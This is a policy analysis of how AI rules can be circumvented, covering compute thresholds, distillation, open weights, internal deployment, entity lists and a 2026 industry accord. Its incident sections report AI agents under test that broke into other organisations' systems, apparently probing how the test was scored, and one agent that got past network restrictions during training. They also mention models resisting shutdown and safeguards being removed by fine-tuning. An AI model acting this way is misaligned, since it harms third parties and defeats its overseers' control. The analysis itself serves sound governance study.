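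Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how long someone ran it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models that have had extra training to make good use of long inference. Ansari looks at controls on use and finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms build on technology that companies already run commercially. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run.

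### Distillation and cumulative counting

Developers can also use inference before releasing a model, to produce training data for the next one. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its program for playing the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated the process with the improved network. Ord warns that a similar loop could produce rapid gains in general AI models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, since developers are building smaller models that are cheap to run, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether anyone has made one work.

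*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, called the parent. The new model can acquire much of the parent's ability with far less compute than it took to train the parent.

Cumulative counting is meant to stop developers from leaving such work out of the total. The EU counts all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, with exceptions that the European Commission lists in its guidelines:

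| Computing used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an existing model whose parameters the developer reuses | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Research that only teaches the developer's staff something | No |
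| Safety tests | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count toward the training compute total. A loop like AlphaGo Zero's would therefore add to that total with each round.

Distillation largely escapes limits set by training compute. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 10^24 to generate answers from it, and trains a new model on those answers with 2 × 10^24. The new model's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold, though it could not exist without the parent. The duties apply to the parent if the company also sells it, but if the company keeps it to itself, they may depend on whether the law covers unreleased models.

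Regulators could close this gap by adding the parent model's training compute to the total for any smaller model that learned from it, but many small developers would then face duties meant for the most advanced models. Under a ban, the gap would probably let existing capabilities spread more than it would let anyone exceed them, because distillation needs a parent model and no one could legally train a stronger one.

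In 2024, Heim and Koessler opposed cumulative counting and wanted regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance concern that run, that later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and that recounting after every modification would be a burden. Recounting is still a burden, but the 1 percent figure predates the long additional training that produces reasoning models, so counting only the main run would now omit much more.

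### Starting from someone else's model

A company that modifies an existing model gets most of the new model's capability from the original training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, a fixed threshold applies instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk.

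The Commission deliberately set the one-third threshold high to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary uses. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A modification could use less than 1 percent of the original compute, far below the threshold, and still produce a much more capable model.

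Other drafters have treated later modifications differently. California's law adds the compute a developer uses for them to the original total. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. MIRI's separate ban on further training above 10^23 operations is much stricter than either, though a modification equivalent to a 20-fold increase in training compute might still fall below that limit.

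Capability tests address this gap more directly because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how its developer achieved it. The Commission can declare that a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler also want testers to apply known improvements to a model before judging it, so that the original developer's tests show what others could get the model to do.

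Tests work better for imposing a duty than for enforcing a ban, because someone has to train a model before anyone can test it. If a test showed that a model was dangerous, Barnett argues, governments could not verify that the developer had deleted every copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### More efficient algorithms

Better methods reduce the compute a given capability requires. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 after about four years, and at the higher rate after little more than one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outperformed GPT-4, an American model released 21 months earlier that outsiders estimate took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

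Most gains in training efficiency are drift. Heim and Koessler describe them as natural progress rather than circumvention, because developers want cheaper training regardless of the law. A ban would give developers another reason to improve efficiency, much as slow links between chips led DeepSeek's engineers to write better software. Only the extra progress caused by the ban would count as displacement.

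The remedy is to lower the threshold over time. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have to fall within a year to about 3 × 10^23 at the slow rate, or below 2 × 10^22 at the fast one. Each reduction brings smaller computers within the ban, and Barnett concedes that control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. (For training spread over many sites, he lists memory limits on unmonitored clusters, a lower size limit for them, checks on internet traffic and intelligence work as possible responses.)

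MIRI's plan would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly, and Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the field. But he admits that a state might refuse to open a classified research programme to its rivals, even if it had nothing to hide.

It is less obvious whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the EU wants to single out the most advanced models, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more models that are no longer among them. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26.

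The Commission can change the compute threshold by a *delegated act*, without the whole law being passed again, much as the ozone treaty's members can adjust a limit without new ratifications. The Commission had not done so by July 2026, two years after the Act took effect. An international ban would need a similar but much faster procedure.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, the relationship between the two keeps changing, and thresholds do not account for what developers can do with a model after training.

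Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited role. A threshold can be a crude filter if a closer examination follows, and under the EU's rules a developer can contest the presumption, while the Commission can add models below the threshold. Other defenders also concede that thresholds are limited. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside the threshold.

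This reply works for a duty, where a mistake in either direction is fairly easy to correct. It doesn't work for a ban, because no further check follows the filter. A ban would prevent harmless models above the threshold and allow dangerous ones below it. MIRI's threshold leaves a margin for error, since it is a hundred times lower than California's. But by Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, about 200 times as much inference could make up that difference on tasks where performance hasn't reached a plateau. A ban at 10^24 could still prevent most large-scale use of more capable models, but stopping a few determined users would also require controlling inference.

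## AI limits set by type of model or stage of use

A compute threshold only matters for models that the law covers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "general-purpose" models, so a specialised model could exceed it without triggering the duties. Legal definitions also determine whether a developer has fewer duties if it publishes its model, and whether those duties begin during training or only at release.

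### Models trained on biological data

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets this definition in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather does not count, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

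A model trained on DNA normally fails this test too, because it produces genetic sequences rather than language or pictures. The Commission allows for exceptions if such a model is unusually general. But the Act also exempts models that people develop and use solely for scientific research, including many biological models.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked, generally required developers to report AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

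The compute figures below are approximate. They come from the developers or from outside estimates.

| Model | What it works on | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the order's 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | no |
| Evo (2024) | DNA | 2 × 10^22 | no |
| ESM3 (2024) | proteins | 1 × 10^24 | yes |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 2 × 10^24 | yes |

Evo 2 used about 20 times as much compute as the American threshold, but only a fifth as much as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even if it had used 50 times as much as it did, the EU's duties would probably not have applied, because they cover only general-purpose models.

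The lower American threshold would also have missed capable models. The original Evo was trained with well under 10^23 operations, yet in September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using it and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. It's uncertain how much such models would help someone make a dangerous virus, since turning a sequence into a living virus still takes laboratory skill.

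The growth of biological models is drift, because scientists built them to study cells and design drugs, and there is no sign that anyone chose a specialised model to avoid a rule for general ones. But if governments restricted the biological help that chatbots can give, people could still get help from specialised models, which the restriction would not cover. This gap was probably known in Europe, because EU negotiators settled the Act's main terms less than six weeks after Biden signed his order.

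Governments can also define models by their capabilities. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that covers AI models above a certain level of cyber capability, according to The Washington Times (2026). It invites developers to give the government early access to these models but rules out a licensing requirement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the order is apparently a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. This definition avoids the problem of measuring compute, but it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses and poor at hacking.

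### Open and closed weights

A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its weights, the numerical values that training produces. With a *closed-weight* model, the developer keeps the weights private and usually lets customers use the model over the internet.

The EU exempts developers of open-source AI models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from writing instructions for companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or if companies with many users need a special licence.

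The exemption for models with published weights doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the safety duties by publishing the weights of a very large model. Publishing a smaller model's weights spares its developer some documentation, which is a poor reason to give away a product it could sell. Many companies, including DeepSeek, publish their weights anyway because doing so attracts users and outside developers. The exemption has therefore probably led few companies to publish weights they would otherwise have kept private.

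The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 distinguished much more sharply between closed and open models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most buyers outside a group of close allies. It did not control published weights, so a company that could not export its model to a foreign customer could still post the weights online for anyone to download. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

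Officials knew about this gap and defended it because they judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time, and they knew of no open model that had used so much compute. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so nobody can measure how much activity it would have displaced. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in November 2026, which also ended the control on model weights, according to the National Law Review.

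Outsiders may do more harm by misusing a published model than a closed one of the same ability. The developer of a published model can't withdraw downloaded copies or refuse to serve a dangerous user. Ansari also finds that further training can remove the safeguards built into a model. A company's own filters and account checks can survive such training, but they don't apply to someone running the model on a private computer. In an invented example, a rule stops 100 harmful uses of closed models, but 50 of them reappear on open models while the other 50 end (L = 0.5). If each displaced use does three times the harm (r = 3), the 50 do as much harm as 150 of the original uses, a rise of 50 percent. The example shows why a rule that gives developers a reason to publish could backfire.

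Restricting open models could also cause displacement. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that limits on access to open weights merely move the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware. The argument seems too strong for casual misuse, because many people would not look for another model, but it is more plausible for a state or a well-funded group that can train its own.

Open models also have benefits that closed models can't fully provide. Researchers can inspect the weights and test safety methods on them without asking a company's permission, and small firms can adapt them cheaply.

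### Incidents before release

Rules that begin when a company sells a model are based on the assumption that the harm comes from customers. Several incidents in 2026 happened before a sale, while companies were training or testing their models.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found a week later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities of AI agents, reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

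At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them used only inside the company, had breached three real organisations since April during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

These cases were accidents in testing that any careful developer has to do. No release rule had pushed the companies into that testing, so the cases weren't displacement. A ban on testing dangerous abilities would leave companies ignorant of what they were about to sell. But the cases show that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers.

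A strict rule at release could make the problem worse. Developers already use their models to write code and do research, so a company that couldn't release a model might still keep it for its own use. The rule would then prevent almost all misuse by customers, because they couldn't use the model, but it could remove almost none of the harm from attacks that a model carries out on its own.

### What the law requires for internal use

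The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models normally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. The legal definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are unaffected.

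Lawyers disagree about how much this leaves out. On the narrow reading, a company has no duties under the Act for a model it uses only for its own research. According to Ansari, Pistillo reads the Act as covering internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Parts of the text support this broader view. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training starts, and developers must assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products is also arguably essential to a service the company provides to others.

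The Commission's guidelines narrow the disagreement a little. They treat everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, so an unreleased upgrade of a model already on sale is probably covered. Coverage is less certain for a completely new model that never leaves the company. Ansari notes that even on the broad reading, nobody has worked out what the duties would require of a company day to day.

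California's law is clearer because it mentions internal use directly. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of these assessments, by default every three months. The law doesn't forbid any internal use, so a developer can comply by describing its precautions and following them.

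The law's list of incidents that developers must report could leave out a case like the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. A test of hacking ability isn't obviously designed to do that, so lawyers could argue either way.

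Some federal proposals would change the line between development and use. The White House's March 2026 framework proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first national AI framework*. A bill that followed, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on model development but let states regulate deployed uses, according to the consultancy EY. It would also introduce federal audits and incident reports for frontier developers. California's provisions on internal use could count as regulation of development, in which case developers would have to meet only the federal law's requirements at that stage.

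A different approach became more likely after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The bill would also explicitly cover one important internal use of AI, by requiring disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

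Six companies have agreed, under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, to monitor their models during training as well as deployment and to prevent unintended access to other people's systems. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that they have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Independent board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord has no penalties of its own, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that a company that breaks its promises could face legal action for misleading the public.

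### Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. Executive Order 14434 gives the new term the meaning that the old one has in federal law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

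The order also asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current one, and what other laws would need to change. Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't require publication. By early December there was no public report that he had delivered one. Trump was still promoting the term, and claimed in a social media post that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

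Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal research and technical standards. These laws mostly fund and organise work on AI, so a new definition would not immediately free companies from many duties. It would matter more if Congress later used it in a law that required audits or set limits.

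A narrow definition could exclude almost every AI system. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical machine that exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If Congress replaced the current definition with that one, laws that now cover software for screening job applicants or detecting fraud would no longer apply to it. Developers of the most advanced models could also argue that their models didn't qualify, because there is no agreed test for whether a model broadly exceeds human abilities.

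The White House wants the definition to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. If that meant the law covered only the newest models, each model would no longer be covered once better ones appeared, even though it was as capable as before. A developer could then avoid a duty by keeping its models slightly behind the leading ones.

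Removing the term "human-defined" from the American definition would broaden it and weaken a possible defence that an agent had pursued a goal nobody gave it. The OECD made this change to a similar definition in 2023, revising it to cover systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU adopted nearly the same wording. But even the current American definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, and a safety duty for everything within it would burden thousands of businesses whose software poses no serious danger.

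### Broad definitions or lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the case for a broad definition, because its general purpose criterion covered chlorine attacks even though chlorine was on none of its lists. A similar rule for AI might cover any model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, whatever its training data or form of release. A developer couldn't escape such a rule by relabelling a product, but might not know until after training whether the rule applied. Regulators and companies would argue over what "substantially" meant, as they can now over "significant generality".

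A list is easier to follow and enforce because a developer can readily tell whether it trained a model mainly on biological sequences and roughly how much compute it used. But a list can miss a capable model that is too small to meet the threshold, as with Evo, and it can be slow to update. Adding HFCs to the ozone treaty took 29 years.

A law can combine the two approaches, as the EU's does, by using a broad definition, a compute threshold that normally decides whether a model meets it, and an authority that can decide unusual cases. Companies in clear cases then know whether the law covers their models, and only unusual models need closer examination. This would be harder in an international agreement, because governments would have to trust a common body to decide the unusual cases. Without one, each government could interpret broad words in favour of its own developers, so a list that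 could be added to quickly would probably work better.

The burden of a broad definition depends on whether it covers more types of model or more stages of use. Covering every type of model would bring in universities, hospitals and small firms. Starting the duties at training instead of at release would add almost no companies, because nearly all of the few that train the largest models eventually sell them. Those companies would mostly have to do some of the same checks earlier. Open-weight models need those checks before publication in any case, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

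## AI limits that name companies or countries

A rule can also restrict companies or countries by name. Officials then don't have to measure a model's training compute or decide what type of model it is, but any company the rule doesn't name can carry on the same activity. The United States has dealt with this problem since 1997, when it created the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods.

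### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The US Entity List was originally meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It now includes organisations that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy for many other reasons. Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could set up new foreign companies to get around the restrictions, and that it often had to publish further rules to list them. For example, BIS listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but added six of its subsidiaries only in March 2025.

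An unlisted subsidiary could lawfully buy American chips for its own use, which counts as displacement, but passing them on to its listed parent broke the rule and counts as concealment. The many extra listings suggest that subsidiaries mattered, but they can't be used to calculate a displacement rate, because some subsidiaries were buying American goods long before BIS listed their parents.

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extends a listing to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50 percent or more. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip buyer and another owns 20 percent, the rule restricts the buyer, even though neither owner has a majority.

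| Who owns the foreign company | Does the rule restrict it? |
|---|---|
| One listed company with 50% | Yes |
| Two listed companies with 30% and 20% | Yes |
| Two listed companies with 30% and 19% | No |
| A company with 50% that is itself half-owned by a listed company | Yes |
| One listed company with 40% that also chooses most of the board | No |

The rule also counts indirect ownership. If listed company A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, the rule restricts C, although A is entitled to only a quarter of C's profits.

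The test depends on ownership, not control, as the National Law Review points out. A listed company could therefore escape the rule by selling one percent of a half-owned subsidiary to a friendly investor while keeping its board seats. BIS expected such workarounds and tells exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign. It can still list such a company by name, and it asked the public whether to lower the 50 percent threshold. The rule also makes more work for exporters, who must now find out who owns a buyer as well as check its name against a list.

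### A gap kept open as a bargaining counter

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it in November 2025 for a year. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, minerals used in magnets and electronics. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) calls the deal the "Busan Agreement".

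On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China also granted two-month extensions of its own pause on the rare-earth curbs (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026) and of its suspension of measures against 11 American entities on a Chinese blacklist (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026).

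The United States had already closed this gap and then reopened it to get something unrelated to the rule, unlike the 1963 test ban, which had its gap from the start. The trade may have been a good one, since American factories need rare earths. But a rule that is useful in bargaining is likely to stay unenforced while the bargaining continues, and the National Law Review expects this one to remain a negotiating tool. By January, listed companies will also have had 14 months' warning to reduce their stakes to below 50 percent.

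A rule that names a country doesn't have to list its companies, and BIS took this approach in its rule on rented chips. The rule covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but a whole company can escape it by leaving China. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, before the rule existed. It also wanted American investors and customers, so export controls were at most part of the reason for the move.

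### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is the closest AI has come to a hurried agreement after a crisis. It followed incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to those failures.

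The companies wrote much of the Trump AI accord themselves, in about a week. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president. He circulated a draft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text before a lunch at the White House.

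The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. According to the Hindustan Times, the executives who attended without signing included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir.

The accord fits on one page and asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

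- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

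The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits.

Companies tend to give up what matters least to them, and the accord fits that pattern. Crowell & Moring note that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Outside auditors and board committees would be a bigger change for some developers, but the accord does not require a company to delay a model if the auditor finds a problem. Amodei, who has called for slower development, signed the accord but described it as only "a start".

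### Who is outside the accord

The accord addresses companies "training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring point out that few companies train such models but many deploy them, and that it is not yet clear whether companies that only deploy them will adopt the accord.

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, and their cloud services also sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When a business uses a signatory's model through one of these services, the developer may not see what the business does with it, so monitoring for misuse depends partly on a company that has not signed the accord. But Microsoft and Amazon, along with Palantir, were among the 15 companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. The 2026 accord started with fewer than half as many members.

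This gap was known, since the executives who didn't sign were in the room. Zuckerberg told reporters that the text was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". But when the White House met the signatories again on 3 December, it named the same six companies, with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it now owns.

That meeting produced the accord's deadlines for internal teams, auditors and board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will only "aim to" have the committees meet on time, and that they promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that they must draft cyber and biological security plans by the end of December. None of these deadlines had passed by early December.

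The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. Microsoft helped found the forum in 2023 and Amazon joined in 2024, so both may help write standards that they haven't promised to meet. Their membership could also give them an easy way to make that promise later.

### Tests of size

Legislators can cover large developers without naming them by using a size threshold, such as the $500 million revenue threshold for the main duties in California's frontier AI law. Illinois's law also has a revenue threshold, and Crowell & Moring notes that it requires safety audits. A size threshold matters more when the duty is expensive, because an audit costs a small company proportionately more than a large one.

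California includes affiliates' revenue when it applies its $500 million limit, so a company can't get below the limit by splitting itself up. This closes the gap that the Entity List left open for decades. Developers below the limit that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build, though, because investors often pay for training long before customers do. A final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a start-up with $1 billion from investors could pay for 14 runs before it had sold anything, leaving aside salaries and experiments. This is realistic, since investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. The company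 has not said how much computing it uses.

The Californian test is also based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $100 million last year and earns $2 billion this year avoids the main duties until January, and AI can change a lot within a year.

Companies are unlikely to hold down their sales to avoid publishing safety reports, so the revenue limit probably moves very little activity. Some developers have no revenue for other reasons, but they are still exempt from the main duties. A strict law with the same limit would give a company a reason to do its riskiest research in a separately owned laboratory that sells nothing.

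### How far behind the outsiders are

If an agreement holds back the companies it names, the benefit lasts only until an outside developer catches up. Suppose the six signatories kept a dangerous capability off the market for a year, and the best outside developer was seven months behind them. The outsider could offer the capability after seven months, so the agreement would have delayed it by seven months rather than twelve.

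Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. This is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were only about three months behind. Both estimates are based on test scores, which may overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on well-known tests.

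The lag measures how soon activity could move, not how much of it would. Many businesses would keep using a signatory's model because it is better or their staff already know it. Someone planning a cyberattack has more reason to switch, especially to an open-weight model. Much of the harm could therefore remain even if the displacement rate is low.

Outsiders also matter more to AI limits than they did to limits on nuclear tests. French and Chinese tests after 1963 added little to the world's fallout, but a single open-weight model can be on computers in every country within days.

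### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the accord, but at least one has since set limits for itself. DeepSeek has published conditions for releasing its most capable models, including restrictions on opening their weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the policy covers cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model reaches the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may keep its weights private unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety.

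DeepSeek makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to show it to anyone. Chinese companies have also published little about safety. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with published safety test results.

Still, if displacement were happening, outsiders would be taking over what the signatories had given up and releasing more dangerous models, not fewer. The change could be a spill-over benefit like those in the crime studies, but the accord probably didn't cause it. Actualno attributes it to more capable Chinese models and to an official Chinese safety framework, published in September 2026, which warned that the most powerful models might get around safeguards and resist being shut down.

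### Claims of copied outputs

How quickly outsiders would catch up depends partly on whether they train on output from the leaders' models. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had trained their models on answers from its model, Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

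These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic said it identified the competitors from internet addresses, account data and information from partners, which outsiders can't check. It has also long argued for stricter controls on chips for China. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the developers gained. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens (a guess), the 16 million would total 32 billion, about 0.2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But developers use far less text to teach an already trained model to reason or write code than to train it initially, so a small amount of good material can improve it noticeably.

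If the claims are true, the copying broke Anthropic's terms of service and is closer to concealment than to displacement. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended that restriction to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in China. Its rules had the same gap for subsidiaries as BIS's Entity List, and Anthropic closed it in nearly the same way a few weeks before BIS did.

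The claims about copying could support or weaken the case for an agreement that names only the leading companies. If the followers depend heavily on copying, they would slow down when the leaders did and take longer than the seven-month lag to catch up. If they copy only to save money and could manage without it, they would still catch up in about seven months. DeepSeek's engineering on restricted chips suggests that it, at least, can do a good deal without copying.

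### What evidence of displacement would look like

It is too early to know whether the accord has displaced activity. The companies have not yet reached the first deadline, and the accord may not have changed what they do so far. If the signatories carry on as before, any growth among non-signatories would be drift rather than displacement.

Once the controls are in place, three kinds of data would help:

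- The timing would be informative if customers moved to outside developers soon after the signatories introduced new controls, and not before. After the American guidance on leveraged loans, banks cut back only once supervisors had clarified it.
- The type of use would matter too. Controls on hacking and biology should drive away people who want help with those subjects much more than people who want help with spreadsheets. If both groups left at the same rate, price or quality would be a likelier cause.
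- Computing and staff could move as well as customers. A signatory might pass risky training runs to a partner or a part-owned company that hasn't signed, which would show up in contracts and chip orders before it showed up in any product.

Much of this information is private. The auditors could collect some of the figures, but only from the six companies that hire them. The baseline would also be difficult to establish, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work in the summer, before the accord, and every major new model shifts customers between companies.

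### The case for naming companies

A list of names is quick to agree on. Zuckerberg's draft became a signed text within about a week, while the EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into a law with a compute threshold. After a serious incident, that speed could matter, provided someone widens the list later.

Naming also makes responsibility clear. A company can dispute whether its model has "significant generality" or how much computing it used, but it can't dispute that its chief executive signed. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can also gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

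A limit that names companies needs to list only a few, because only a handful can afford the largest training runs, much as a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Universities and small businesses left off the list have no paperwork to file.

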